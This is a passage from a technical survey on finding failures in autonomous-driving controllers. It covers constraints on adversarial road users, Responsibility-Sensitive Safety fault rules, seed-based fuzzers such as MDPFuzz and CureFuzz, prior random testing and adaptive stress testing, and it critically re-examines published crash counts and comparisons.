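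One remedy is to limit what other road users may do. Kuutti and colleagues keep the acceleration of the adversary's car between −6 and 2 metres per second squared and, in their first experiment, its speed between 17 and 30 metres per second. The adversary also drives in front, so it cannot ram the controller's car from behind. *Adversarial Stress Test for Autonomous Vehicle via Series Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2024) replaces some fixed limits with penalties on the adversary for abrupt acceleration and for breaking traffic rules.

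Limits are easy to apply, but they can exclude real dangers. Corso, Du and colleagues assume that a car can brake at up to 6.9 metres per second squared, so a lead car limited to 6 would never brake that hard. The test result can also depend on the limit. One of the two controllers that Kuutti and colleagues tested had no collisions when the lead car's top speed was 30 metres per second, but averaged one or two per 2,500 runs when they raised the top speed to 35.

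Even when each scenario parameter is within its permitted range, the combination can make a crash unavoidable. For example, two cars may have permitted speeds but start too close together to avoid a collision.

### Rules of responsibility

Another remedy is to let other road users behave badly but count a crash only if the controller's car was at fault. The best-known set of rules for deciding fault is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains that RSS aims to guarantee that a car will not cause an accident, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it will never be in one.

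RSS starts from a safe distance. For two cars driving in the same direction it is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ now stands for the rear car's response time rather than for robustness. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, on the assumption that it accelerates at a the whole time. The third is its stopping distance if it then brakes at b_min, the least braking that RSS requires. The last subtracts the stopping distance of the front car, which may brake as hard as b_max.

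Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. RSS then requires a proper response, which depends on which distance became unsafe last. If it was the lengthwise distance, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder once its response time is over. If it was the sideways distance, both cars must stop moving towards each other sideways. Two cars driving towards each other in the same lane share the duty to avoid a collision, as in the formal verification of RSS in *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023). Whoever fails to respond properly is responsible for the crash.

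The result depends heavily on the numbers in the formula. Corso, Du and colleagues set the response time to zero, because their simulated car has no built-in delay, and both braking values to 6.9 metres per second squared. In the earlier example, with the cars at 30 and 20 metres per second, this gives a safe distance of 36 metres, so a 40-metre gap is safe. A response time of one second, with a set to their value of 1 metre per second squared, raises the safe distance to 71 metres and makes the same gap dangerous. With no response time and equal speeds, the formula gives zero, so a car could follow at any distance. Corso, Du and colleagues warn that industrial users need to choose these values carefully.

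They then changed the definition of failure at their pedestrian crossing, so that a collision counted only if the car had responded improperly for more than a set fraction of the run. They trained one adversary with the ordinary score and one with the RSS score, and took 1,000 runs from each. With the ordinary score, the car was not at fault in most of the collisions. With the RSS score, every collision included some improper behaviour, which in most cases took up more than a quarter of the run. The new definition therefore changed which collisions the search found, but these results don't show that it assigns fault correctly. In one collision, the car failed to stop for a pedestrian because of measurement errors that the adversary had added. Under RSS, the car is at fault, although the controller may have responded correctly to what it observed.

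RSS can also be too lenient, since it evaluates a car's behaviour only once the situation has become dangerous. In another of their examples, the car brakes hard but still hits the pedestrian with its front corner. RSS classes the car's behaviour as proper at every step, although a more careful driver might have slowed down sooner.

Fault in a crash can depend on who had the right of way, which distances alone do not settle. Cai and colleagues describe two crashes during a left turn across oncoming traffic. In one, the turning car brakes properly in three of the last four frames, but they blame it because the oncoming vehicle had the right of way. In the other, they blame the oncoming vehicle because it fails to brake and hits the side of the turning car. They decide right of way after the run. To find more crashes in which the car under test is at fault, they add a term to their adversary's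 reward that grows with the share of frames in which that car responds improperly. Across tests of a hand-written driver and Interfuser, an end-to-end system with cameras and a laser scanner, the added term raised the average share of frames with improper responses from 1.79 to 3.55 percent.

### A second driver

When the controller under test fails in a scenario, Kang and colleagues run an independently trained controller in the same scenario and count the failure only if the second controller completes the task. This way, they don't have to write rules about blame. They apply this check to every crash their fuzzing methods find. For Roach, the second controller is CaRL, the most reliable driving policy they had for CARLA. CaRL failed in 2.5 percent of random scenarios, compared with 7.2 percent for Roach.

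If CaRL completes a scenario that Roach fails, a driver could have survived it, and Roach's failure points to something engineers could improve. If CaRL fails too, the scenario may be impossible, or both controllers may have the same weakness. The check cannot tell these apart, so it discards the failure. For example, if a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and both controllers pass the van too fast to stop, the check discards the crash even though a slower driver would have avoided it.

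The failure rates limit how many of Roach's failures the check can discard under random testing. In 1,000 random scenarios, Roach would fail about 72 times and CaRL about 25 times. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail in about two scenarios, and the check would discard almost nothing. If Roach also failed in every scenario where CaRL failed, the check would discard 25 of Roach's 72 failures, or more than a third. The true number is probably above two, because a scenario that is hard for one controller is often hard for the other, and controllers trained in the same simulator can learn the same mistakes. The check could discard an even larger share of the failures found by a search that steers towards hard scenarios.

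A tester could recover some of these failures by adding more reference drivers and counting a failure if at least one of them survives the scenario. This would work best with drivers built in different ways, since a near-copy of CaRL would probably crash in the same scenarios as CaRL.

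## Searching over starting conditions

After deciding what to vary and which runs count as failures, a tester has to choose which scenarios to run. The simplest search methods set the starting situation, let the controller drive without interference until the run ends, and use the result to choose the next start. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) changes only the start because successive moments of a run must be consistent with each other. Moving a car between two camera frames would give the controller a jump that could not happen on a road, but if the car is moved before the run begins, the simulator computes everything that follows.

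### MDPFuzz step by step

MDPFuzz is a fuzzer that keeps a pool of scenarios it has already run, called seeds, and makes small changes to them. To fill the pool, the tester draws scenarios at random, for two hours in most of the original experiments. MDPFuzz runs each one twice, once as drawn and once with a tiny random change to the start. The seed's sensitivity is the size of the difference between the two total rewards, so it is high when a slightly different start leads to a very different result.

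Suppose the pool for the car-following network holds three seeds with sensitivities of 2, 5 and 13. MDPFuzz picks each seed with probability proportional to its sensitivity, so it picks the third 65 percent of the time. In that seed, the follower starts at 28 metres per second, 45 metres behind a slowing leader, and the run earned a total reward of 60. MDPFuzz changes the speed and distance slightly, say to 28.5 metres per second and 42 metres, and runs the network again.

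If the cars collide, MDPFuzz adds the scenario to its list of crashes but not to the pool. If they don't collide but the reward drops, say to 48, the scenario joins the pool. This assumes that a start that made the controller do worse is closer to one that makes it fail. MDPFuzz then measures the new seed's sensitivity, which takes another run. If the sensitivity is 17, the probability that MDPFuzz picks this seed next is 17/37, or 46 percent.

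A run with no collision and no drop in reward can still earn its scenario a place in the pool if it looks new. MDPFuzz judges this with two Gaussian mixture models, which describe a cloud of data points as a sum of bell-shaped clusters. One model covers single states and the other covers pairs of successive states. For a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the density is

d = p(s₀) × [p(s₀, s₁) / p(s₀)] × [p(s₁, s₂) / p(s₁)] × …

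with one ratio for each step of the run. Each ratio estimates how usual it is for one state to follow another, and the Markov assumption, that the next state depends only on the present one, justifies multiplying them. If d falls below a threshold of 0.01, MDPFuzz keeps the scenario whatever its reward. It also updates both models, so that similar runs look less new in future.

Pang and colleagues tested five controllers, including two that drove in CARLA, for 12 hours each. They found 598 crashes in total and more than 80 for every controller, but they did not compare these numbers with random testing.

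### Does the density model help?

Later papers disagree about what Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) found in their replication, *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write that it found the density model effective but time-consuming. Kang and colleagues write that it showed simpler fuzzing often does better. The replication supports the account by Kang and colleagues.

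Mazouni and Gotlieb began with the original code and found several bugs. In a navigation game, for example, the pool ended up holding the final state of each run instead of its start, so new tests began where old ones had finished. The key comparison is between MDPFuzz and a version without the density model, but the code included that version for only one of the four tasks. For that task, the program still computed every density without using it, which wasted time. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original experiments used this slowed-down version.

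With the bugs fixed and the needless calculations removed, the simpler version found more failures on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, CARLA, MDPFuzz with the density model found more crashes in 24 hours, even though the simpler version ran as many tests in only 16 hours. The CARLA result is the median of three runs.

Mazouni and Gotlieb then rewrote both versions from the published algorithm, added random testing and three more tasks, and gave each method 5,000 tests. This time the simpler version found at least as many failures on all seven tasks, including a third more in CARLA. They also tried 20 other combinations of settings for the density model, found none that justified using it, and concluded that the model "is not needed".

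The evidence in its favour therefore comes from one task, run with one version of the code. The original code also differs from the published algorithm. It caps each ratio in the density formula at 1 and updates the models with only part of each run. One of these changes may explain the CARLA result, but Mazouni and Gotlieb did not test them separately.

Density is a poor guide, probably because the formula multiplies one ratio per step. Over 200 steps, the product is about 10³⁵ times the starting value if every ratio is 1.5, and about 10⁻⁶⁰ times if every ratio is 0.5. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that most densities were close to zero or infinity, which makes it hard to rank runs by novelty. The calculation can also be very slow. For a simulated humanoid robot, Lin and colleagues needed about 553 seconds to analyse one run. Preparing 2,000 seeds would have taken more than 12 days, so they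 switched the density model off.

### Other ways to guide the search

He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, keep the pool but measure novelty more quickly. Their method, CureFuzz, uses two small neural networks that receive the same simulator states. The target network has fixed random weights, so its outputs carry no meaning. The predictor network learns to reproduce those outputs for states seen during testing. Because it is trained more on familiar kinds of states, its errors on them are small, while its errors on unfamiliar states stay large. The predictor's mean squared error over a run is the run's novelty score. He and colleagues report an analysis time in CARLA of 0.008 seconds for CureFuzz and 0.855 seconds for MDPFuzz.

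CureFuzz also changes how the fuzzer picks seeds. It gives each seed a score

E = e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γq

and picks seeds in proportion to it. Here r is the total reward, i is the novelty score, and q is the distance between the final states of two runs with slightly different starts. The constants α, β and γ set the balance between them. A seed therefore scores highly if the controller did badly, if the run was unusual, or if a small change to the start led somewhere else. A new scenario that doesn't crash joins the pool if its novelty passes a threshold or its reward is lower than that of the seed it came from.

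Kang and colleagues' G-Model generates scenarios with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into samples resembling its training data. The model first learns what ordinary scenarios look like, and further training rewards it for scenarios whose runs end in unfamiliar states. One objection, from He and colleagues, is that this ignores the hundreds of states before the end. Lin and colleagues report that the model failed to converge during training and proposed scenarios outside the permitted range, which they moved to the nearest edge. In their version of MountainCar, 19 of 20 attempts found no failure in 100,000 tests.

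SeqDivFuzz saves simulator time by stopping repetitive runs early. At set checkpoints, a network the tester trained beforehand compares the run so far with stored reference runs. If the run is too similar to them, SeqDivFuzz abandons it. This should leave more time for unusual runs, but it can cut off a run that begins like many others and would have ended in a crash.

In *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues use quality-diversity search, an evolutionary method that looks for a varied collection of bad scenarios instead of a single worst one. In a common version, MAP-Elites, the tester chooses a few numbers that describe behaviour, such as a car's average speed and largest steering angle, and divides their ranges into a grid. Each cell keeps only the lowest-reward scenario found so far with that behaviour. A scenario that leads to a slow-speed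 crash can therefore be kept even if one that leads to a motorway pile-up has a lower reward. The tester has to choose these numbers by hand, and a poor choice can put quite different failures in the same cell.

A search can also use a failure predictor trained on logs of earlier runs. Indago, by Biagiola and Tonella, searches for scenarios with a high predicted probability of failure. Running the predictor is much faster than running a driving simulator, so the search can consider many candidates for each one it simulates. STARLA, by Zolfagharian and colleagues, predicts failure from the sequence of states in a run. It first simplifies the states using Q-values, the controller's estimates of how much reward each action will bring. Q-values are internal to the controller, so STARLA is not strictly a black-box method.

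Both predictors must learn from examples of failure, but a good controller rarely fails. If it fails once in 1,000 runs, a log of 10,000 runs contains about ten failures. A tester can collect more from early in training, when the controller still fails often, but Pang and colleagues point out that this assumes weak controllers fail in the same way as strong ones.

### Spreading the tests out

Lin and colleagues propose Prior Random Testing, which uses no rewards or observations from earlier runs. It relies on two ideas: starting conditions that lead to failure are often close together, so after a series of safe runs the best place to look is far from all of their starting conditions; and a person who understands the task can often guess which starting conditions are hardest.

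Suppose a scenario is described by one number between 0 and 1, and the tester has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The midpoint of the widest gap between tests, 0.5, is 0.2 away from the nearest earlier test. The upper end of the range, 1, is 0.3 away from its nearest test, so the tester tries 1 next and then 0.5.

The actual method adds some randomness, so a new test usually lands near the chosen point rather than on it. When a scenario is described by several numbers, finding the point farthest from all earlier tests takes too much computation, so the method sets the numbers one at a time. It starts with the number that has the widest gap and sets its value. It then keeps only the earlier tests close to that value and repeats these steps for the remaining numbers.

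The example also shows that the method favours the ends of the range, because an end has a neighbour on only one side. This suits tasks such as Cart Pole, where a cart must keep a pole upright and extreme starts are the hardest. In MountainCar, the hardest start should be at rest near the valley floor, so Lin and colleagues rearranged the range to make the method begin in the middle.

They measured how many tests each method needed to find its first failure, averaged over 20 repeats:

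| Task | Prior Random Testing | Random testing, measured | Random testing, expected from the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 63 | 492 | 442 |
| Lunar Lander | 70 | 533 | 610 |
| MountainCar | 444 | 2,177 | 1,786 |
| Humanoid | 525 | 1,261 | 893 |

Lin and colleagues claim that their method needs over 50 percent fewer tests than random testing to find a failure, and their measured averages support this on all four tasks. The smallest reduction is 58 percent, on the humanoid. This may overstate the method's advantage, because random testing seems to have been unlucky on that task. The humanoid controller failed 112 times in a separate set of 100,000 random tests, so random testing should need about 893 tests on average to find a failure. Compared with that number, the reduction is 41 percent. On the other three tasks, it remains at least 75 percent.

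None of the four is an ordinary driving task, since even MountainCar has no road or traffic. Lin and colleagues suggest that more vehicles make a CARLA scenario harder, but they did not test this. It is also unclear how the method would use such a hint for Roach. Higher speed predictably makes Cart Pole harder, but neither end of the range for another car's position on the map is obviously more dangerous.

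### Twelve hours of testing Roach

Kang and colleagues compared five of these methods with random testing on three tasks, including Roach in CARLA. Each method started from the same 100 seeds and ran for 12 hours, and they repeated the experiment five times. They counted only valid crashes, meaning those in scenarios that a second controller completed. The table gives the averages for Roach, with the standard deviation of the crash count as a percentage of its mean:

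| Method | Tests run | Unique crashes | Standard deviation | Crashes per 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 1,909 | 291 | 55% | 15.2 |
| Quality-diversity search | 2,175 | 195 | 68% | 9.0 |
| Diffusion model | 2,380 | 188 | 9% | 7.9 |
| Random testing | 2,377 | 157 | 5% | 6.6 |
| CureFuzz | 2,217 | 140 | 42% | 6.3 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2,067 | 77 | 67% | 3.8 |

MDPFuzz has the highest average, but its results varied greatly between repeats. Its standard deviation of 55 percent is about 160 crashes, so the average over five repeats has a standard error of about 72. MDPFuzz leads random testing by 134 crashes, slightly less than twice that error. It leads quality-diversity search by 96 crashes, about the same as the combined standard error of the two averages. Kang and colleagues used a significance test and ranked MDPFuzz alone in first place, but their ranking covers all three tasks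 together. The CARLA results alone are too noisy to rank the top methods.

They attribute the success of MDPFuzz largely to its speed. Speed may explain why it beat some of the slower fuzzers on the small tasks, but not why it beat random testing, which ran more tests on all three. In CARLA, MDPFuzz ran about a fifth fewer tests than random testing, but each test was more than twice as likely to end in a valid crash. Its advantage over random testing must come from its choice of scenarios.

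It is less clear whether the density model contributed to this. Kang and colleagues say they used the updated version of MDPFuzz from the replication, which can run with or without the density model, according to *Replicate of MDPFuzz* on PyPI. They describe MDPFuzz as lightweight, which suggests they switched the density model off.

They also measured how early each method found its crashes, using the area under a graph of the running total against time in hours. A method that finds crashes at a steady pace for 12 hours has an area of six times its final total. Random testing comes very close to this, with an area of 937 for 157 crashes. MDPFuzz has the largest area, 1,622, but a steady pace would have given slightly more, 1,746. It therefore found crashes somewhat faster later in the run, as one would expect from a search that builds on its earlier results. The crashes from quality-diversity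 search came even later on average, with an area of 993 against 1,170 for a steady pace.

He and colleagues had found a very different order. They tested a reinforcement-learning controller in CARLA, also in five 12-hour runs. CureFuzz found an average of 295 crashes, the diffusion model 158 and MDPFuzz 120. They did not include random testing. Their controller drove from camera images, whereas Roach uses a perfect map. They also compared CureFuzz with the earlier MDPFuzz, including its density model, and did not check crashes with a second controller. Any of these differences could have changed the order, so neither ranking can be relied on for a new controller.

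The software may also affect the results. On BipedalWalker, a task in which a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, Kang and colleagues started from 1,000 seeds, and CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 unique crashes in every repeat. They explain that CureFuzz discards seeds aggressively and ran out within eight hours. The count suggests that each seed left the pool after one crash. In He and colleagues' published algorithm, however, seeds never leave the pool. Lin and colleagues also noticed that the settings in CureFuzz's public code don't match the formulas in its paper.

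### What a crash count rewards

Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if they differ in either the starting scenario or the path that follows. Most of the numbers in a CARLA scenario can change by tiny amounts, so in practice almost any new crash counts as unique. For example, if Roach hits the same parked van from two starts a few centimetres apart, that counts as two unique crashes.

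This rewards a method that finds one dangerous region and stays there, which MDPFuzz tends to do because of how it picks seeds. Near a region of crashes, a tiny change to the starting conditions can turn a safe run into a crash and change the reward sharply. Seeds there have high sensitivity, so MDPFuzz picks them often. It doesn't return the crashing scenarios to the pool, but it keeps picking their close neighbours.

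To measure variety, Kang and colleagues grouped the crashes from each method into clusters, once by their starting scenarios and once by the path of the run:

| Method (CARLA) | Clusters of starting scenarios | Clusters of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Quality-diversity search | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Diffusion model | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Random testing | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| CureFuzz | 12.0 | 7.4 |
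| SeqDivFuzz | 10.0 | 8.4 |

The 291 crashes from MDPFuzz fall into an average of only 2.0 clusters of behaviour, compared with 6.2 for the 157 crashes from random testing. An engineer looking for different faults to fix might learn more from the random-testing crashes, even though there are fewer of them. MDPFuzz scored 2.0 in all five repeats, which is probably the lowest possible score, because the formula used to choose the number of clusters measures how well they are separated and needs at least two. SeqDivFuzz found the fewest crashes but spread them over an average of 8.4 clusters, although this number varied widely between repeats.

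Varied starting conditions do not guarantee varied crashes. The diffusion model's crashes came from only two clusters of starting scenarios but showed the widest range of behaviour. On BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz had the opposite result, with 8.0 clusters of starting conditions and 2.0 of behaviour.

Kang and colleagues examined four BipedalWalker crashes from two clusters and found that the robot fell forwards in one cluster and backwards in the other. This suggests that the clusters separate different kinds of failure, but four crashes are a small sample. One cluster could also contain crashes with several causes, so a cluster does not necessarily correspond to a single fault.

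The number of distinct crashes can also depend on how finely the tester divides the state variables. He et al. split each variable's range into equal intervals and counted how many cells of the resulting grid contained a crash. With 100 intervals per variable, CureFuzz's crashes in CARLA filled about three times as many cells as MDPFuzz's (89 versus 30). With five intervals, the same crashes filled almost equal numbers of cells (10 versus 9).

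Kang and colleagues found almost no overlap between the starting scenarios in which different methods caused crashes, and recommend combining methods. Low overlap is weak evidence that the methods expose different faults, because two searches through 63 numbers would rarely find exactly the same start. The differences between the methods' clusters are a better reason to combine them. For example, a tester could use MDPFuzz to collect many examples of one kind of crash and the diffusion model to look for other kinds.

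### Why random testing is hard to beat

Random testing spends almost no time choosing the next test. This matters little in CARLA, where even random testing averaged about 18 seconds per test and MDPFuzz, the slowest method, averaged about 23, but it matters a great deal on the small tasks. On BipedalWalker, random testing completed 444,764 tests and found 8,026 crashes, while SeqDivFuzz completed 7,413 tests and found 97 crashes. Only MDPFuzz found more than random testing, with 11,945. On MountainCar, where a scenario has only one number to vary, MDPFuzz found 5,861 crashes and random testing found 5,731.

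A search guided by reward also needs lower rewards to indicate that a run is closer to failure. In Cart Pole, every successful run earns exactly 500 points, so the reward does not distinguish a comfortable success from a narrow one. Lin and colleagues found that random testing needed 492 tests on average to find a first failure in Cart Pole, compared with 1,617 for quality-diversity search, 2,183 for CureFuzz and 2,341 for MDPFuzz. In Lunar Lander, some safe starting conditions in the middle of the range earn low rewards, which can lead the search away from the failures near the edge.

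The reward can help the search a lot when it fits the task. In MountainCar, low-reward starts surround the failures, and MDPFuzz found its first failure after 96 tests, not counting the 2,000 successful runs that Lin and colleagues gave it as a starting pool. Random testing took 2,177 tests. On average, random testing would find about one failure in 2,000 tests, so the true saving is much smaller than the difference between 96 and 2,177.

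A drop in a driving reward may or may not indicate danger. The reward usually falls when a car drifts out of its lane, which may well come before a crash, but it can also fall when a car waits in a queue. A fuzzer that keeps every scenario with a lower reward will collect both. A safety measure such as the smallest time to collision would be a more direct guide, provided it covers the kind of danger the tester is looking for.

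There are also doubts about guided search methods that intervene during a run. An earlier study found that reinforcement learning combined with a search for several kinds of failure outperformed random testing on an automated driving system. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison under the same settings but removed a confounding factor, and the advantage disappeared (*Reinforcement learning for online testing of autonomous driving systems*).

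Random testing also works better when the policy fails often. Roach produced a valid crash in about one of every 15 random tests, or roughly every five minutes. For a controller that fails once in 100,000 runs, the same 12 hours of random testing would have a 2 percent chance of finding a failure. A guided search could improve more on random testing in that case, but the scenarios in its starting pool may all earn high rewards, leaving it no indication of which direction to search.

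## Searching over sequences of events with adversarial agents

To find crashes that depend on events during a run, a tester can use a second program, called an adversary, that decides at every step how other road users behave or what errors appear in the controller's sensor readings. The adversary's actions are called disturbances.

Random disturbances seldom produce a dangerous sequence, because they tend to cancel out. Kuutti and colleagues let their lead car change its acceleration every 40 milliseconds, within a range from −6 to 2 metres per second squared. If a program drew each value uniformly at random from that range, a quarter of the values would be −4 or lower. Braking that hard for two seconds would take 50 such values in a row, which has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. An adversary can learn from earlier runs to keep braking.

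Most adversaries are trained with reinforcement learning. The controller under test no longer changes, so Cai and colleagues treat it as part of the adversary's environment. The adversary is then the only learner in an ordinary Markov decision process, and a tester can train it with standard algorithms without knowing the controller's weights.

### The reward in adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses an adversary to search for the most likely failure. Its developers first applied it to software that prevents mid-air collisions. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) applied it to driving. Others have since used it on camera images and in slower, more detailed simulators, as in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021).

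The simulator has to offer three operations: initialise a run, advance it by one step under a given disturbance, and report whether the run has ended. Each step also returns the probability of the disturbance and whether the run has reached a failure. The adversary does not need access to the simulator's internal state. The disturbances determine everything random in the run, so the same start followed by the same disturbances always leads to the same situation. The adversary can therefore use the list of past disturbances in place of the state, and return to any earlier moment by replaying the list up to that point.

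Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, set out the general reward. It has three cases, shown here without an optional training term that testers can add to the third:

- 0 if the run reaches a failure
- −α − βd if the run ends without a failure
- log P(a) at every other step

Here a is the disturbance, P(a) is its probability, and d measures how far the run was from failure when it ended, such as the distance between car and pedestrian. The distance term βd is also optional. The constants α and β are large: in the pedestrian study below, they are 10,000 and 1,000. (Taken literally, the published formula puts a minus sign before log P(a), which would reward unlikely disturbances, but the explanation beside it makes the intended direction clear.)

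The logarithm matters because adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. If the disturbances are independent, the sum over a run is the log-probability of the whole sequence. Suppose that in each second a lead driver keeps a steady speed with probability 0.90, brakes gently with probability 0.09 and brakes as hard as possible with probability 0.01. The table shows three invented runs, each with four disturbances before the end:

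| Lead driver's actions | Ending | Probability | Sum of logs | Reward at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, gentle, gentle, gentle | Crash | 0.00066 | −7.3 | 0 | −7.3 |
| Steady, steady, hard, hard | Crash | 0.00008 | −9.4 | 0 | −9.4 |
| Steady throughout | Safe, 12 m apart | 0.66 | −0.4 | −22,000 | −22,000.4 |

The crash after gentle braking is about eight times as likely as the crash after hard braking and earns the higher total. The safe run is by far the most likely of the three, but its penalty is so large that any crash scores higher. The distance term helps before the adversary has found a crash. Without it, a run that ends 3 metres from a collision would score about the same as one that ends 30 metres away.

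The reward in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) treats all failures alike, so once the search finds one, it optimizes only for the sequence's probability. It can therefore return a bump at walking pace instead of a slightly less likely fatal collision. The method also needs accurate models of the other road users, and training can converge on a failure that is more likely than similar ones but not the most likely overall. Even if it finds the most likely failure, that failure's probability doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate, because thousands of slightly less likely sequences can add up.

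### Tree search and deep reinforcement learning

The tester can choose which algorithm, or solver, trains the adversary. Early work used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree whose branches are disturbances. In each round, the algorithm follows promising branches from the start of the run to the edge of the tree and adds a new disturbance there. It then completes the run with a simple default rule and uses the result to update its estimates for every branch it followed. Because a pedestrian's acceleration can take infinitely many values, the version in the pedestrian study limits how quickly the algorithm adds new branches.

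Deep reinforcement learning replaces the tree with a neural network. In the pedestrian study, the network takes each pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car and outputs the centre and spread of a bell curve, from which the program draws the next disturbance. Training makes disturbances that earned more reward more likely. The network can apply what it has learned in one situation to similar ones, while tree search estimates each branch separately.

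However, the network has to observe the simulator after every step, and Corso and colleagues note in their survey that this may not be easy with large simulators. They describe a version with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of the run and needs only the starting state and the previous disturbance. This version can also learn to handle many starting states at once.

The distance term is also a problem when a tester doesn't know how to measure closeness to failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) avoids the term by using Go-Explore, which first explores with a tree and then trains a network to make the result more robust.

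Some searches over sequences don't train an adversary. A rapidly exploring random tree picks a random target situation, finds the closest situation reached so far and looks for a disturbance that moves the run towards the target. Las Vegas tree search favours extreme disturbances and holds them for longer, on the assumption that these are more likely to cause a failure. Such a search would quickly produce the two seconds of hard braking that independent random draws almost never produce.

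### The pedestrian crossing

Koren and colleagues tested a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The adversary controlled each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements. The car followed hand-written rules, a version of the Intelligent Driver Model that brakes for the nearest pedestrian in the road but ignores anyone still on the pavement. Koren and colleagues state that this model does not drive safely, and they wanted to see whether the method would find its weaknesses.

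In scenario 1, one pedestrian starts 2 metres from the middle of the near lane. In scenario 2, the pedestrian starts 4 metres away. Scenario 3 has two pedestrians, one on each side. Both solvers found collisions in all three scenarios:

| Scenario | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | Tree search: reward without sensor errors | Deep RL: simulator steps | Deep RL: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
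| 1 | 491 million | −131 | −71 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| 2 | 1.85 million | −38 | −15 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| 3 | 1,610 million | −161 | −104 | 1 million | −52 |

Koren and colleagues write that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1 percent of the steps that tree search needed. This is true in scenarios 1 and 3, but in scenario 2 it needed 43 percent. The tree-search step counts are averages over 100 runs, multiplied by 100 to represent the work needed for a confident result. Compared with a single run of tree search, deep reinforcement learning used about a sixth of the steps in scenario 1 and a sixteenth in scenario 3, but 43 times as many in scenario 2. The tree-search counts also stop at the first collision, before the search reaches its final answer.

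The rewards depend on a substitute for log-probability. At each ordinary step, the adversary loses log(1 + M) points, where M is the Mahalanobis distance of the disturbance from its average. For a disturbance that is a single number, M is the number of standard deviations from the average. This penalty ranks individual disturbances correctly by probability but can rank sequences wrongly. The adversary loses 2.4 points for one disturbance of 10 standard deviations and 6.9 points for ten disturbances of 1 standard deviation, although the ten mild disturbances are more than 10¹⁹ times as probable under the bell curve that Koren and colleagues assume.

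This puts tree search at a disadvantage because it left small sensor errors throughout its runs. In scenario 1, those errors account for 60 of the 131 points it lost. If they are excluded, deep reinforcement learning is still ahead in every scenario, but by much less in scenario 1. Koren and colleagues also trained the deep reinforcement learning agent with a discount factor of 0.99. Over 100 steps, this gives the last disturbance only 37 percent of the weight of the first, so an unlikely event is penalized less if it comes late. *Adaptive Stress Testing* sets the factor to 1 to avoid distorting the sequence's probability.

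Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for the collisions in scenarios 1 and 3, where a pedestrian turns towards the car. They blame the car in scenario 2, where ordinary walking leads to a collision with almost no added disturbance and the car does not react until the pedestrian steps into the road. They suggest that the car should look beyond the kerb. An engineer can act on this finding, and scenario 2's reward of −1.7 indicates that such a collision would be likely under the paper's model of pedestrians.

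### An adversarial lead car

Kuutti and colleagues used an adversary against two neural networks that follow another car on a motorway, one trained by imitation learning and the other by reinforcement learning. Both are meant to stay 2 seconds behind the lead car. In earlier work, each had completed ten hours of simulated driving behind a lead car with manually defined manoeuvres, including emergency ones, and neither had crashed. The imitation-learned network looked safer in those tests because its time headway never fell below 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for the other.

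The adversary drives the lead car. It observes the follower's speed and acceleration, the difference in speed between the two cars, and the time headway, then chooses its own acceleration. Its reward at each step is one divided by the time headway in seconds, up to a maximum of 100, so a headway of 2 seconds earns 0.5 and a headway of half a second earns 2. Road friction varies at random between runs, and neither driver can observe it.

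This reward has no probability term, so the method is falsification rather than a search for the most likely failure. The adversary looks for any collision within its speed and acceleration limits, however strange the driving that leads to it. The reward has no collision term either, so a headway of 0.1 seconds held for 100 steps would earn more than a single crash would, although neither follower would normally stay that close.

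Kuutti and colleagues tried four speed ranges for the lead car. For each range and each network, they trained five adversaries for 2,500 runs of up to five minutes, which makes 100,000 runs in total. The table gives averages per adversary:

| Lead car's speed (m/s) | Imitation learning: collisions | Imitation learning: run with first collision | Reinforcement learning: collisions | Reinforcement learning: run with first collision |
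|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 to 30 | 486.6 | 563 | 0 | none |
| 12 to 30 | 799.6 | 245 | 0 | none |
| 17 to 35 | 315.2 | 1,031 | 1.2 | 2,451 |
| 12 to 35 | 644.0 | 579 | 2.0 | 922 |

(The published table has 0.0 where this one has "none".) Altogether, the adversaries caused 11,227 collisions with the imitation-learned network and 16 with the reinforcement-learned one. This reverses the ranking from the manual tests. The totals are not failure rates, because the adversaries were learning to cause crashes throughout.

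Some of the first-collision averages probably leave out adversaries that never caused a collision. An average of five whole numbers must have an even digit in the tenths place, but two of the published values are 245.3 and 922.3. Kuutti and colleagues also write that collisions with the reinforcement-learned network came only at the very end of training, which fits the average of 2,451 but not the average of 922.

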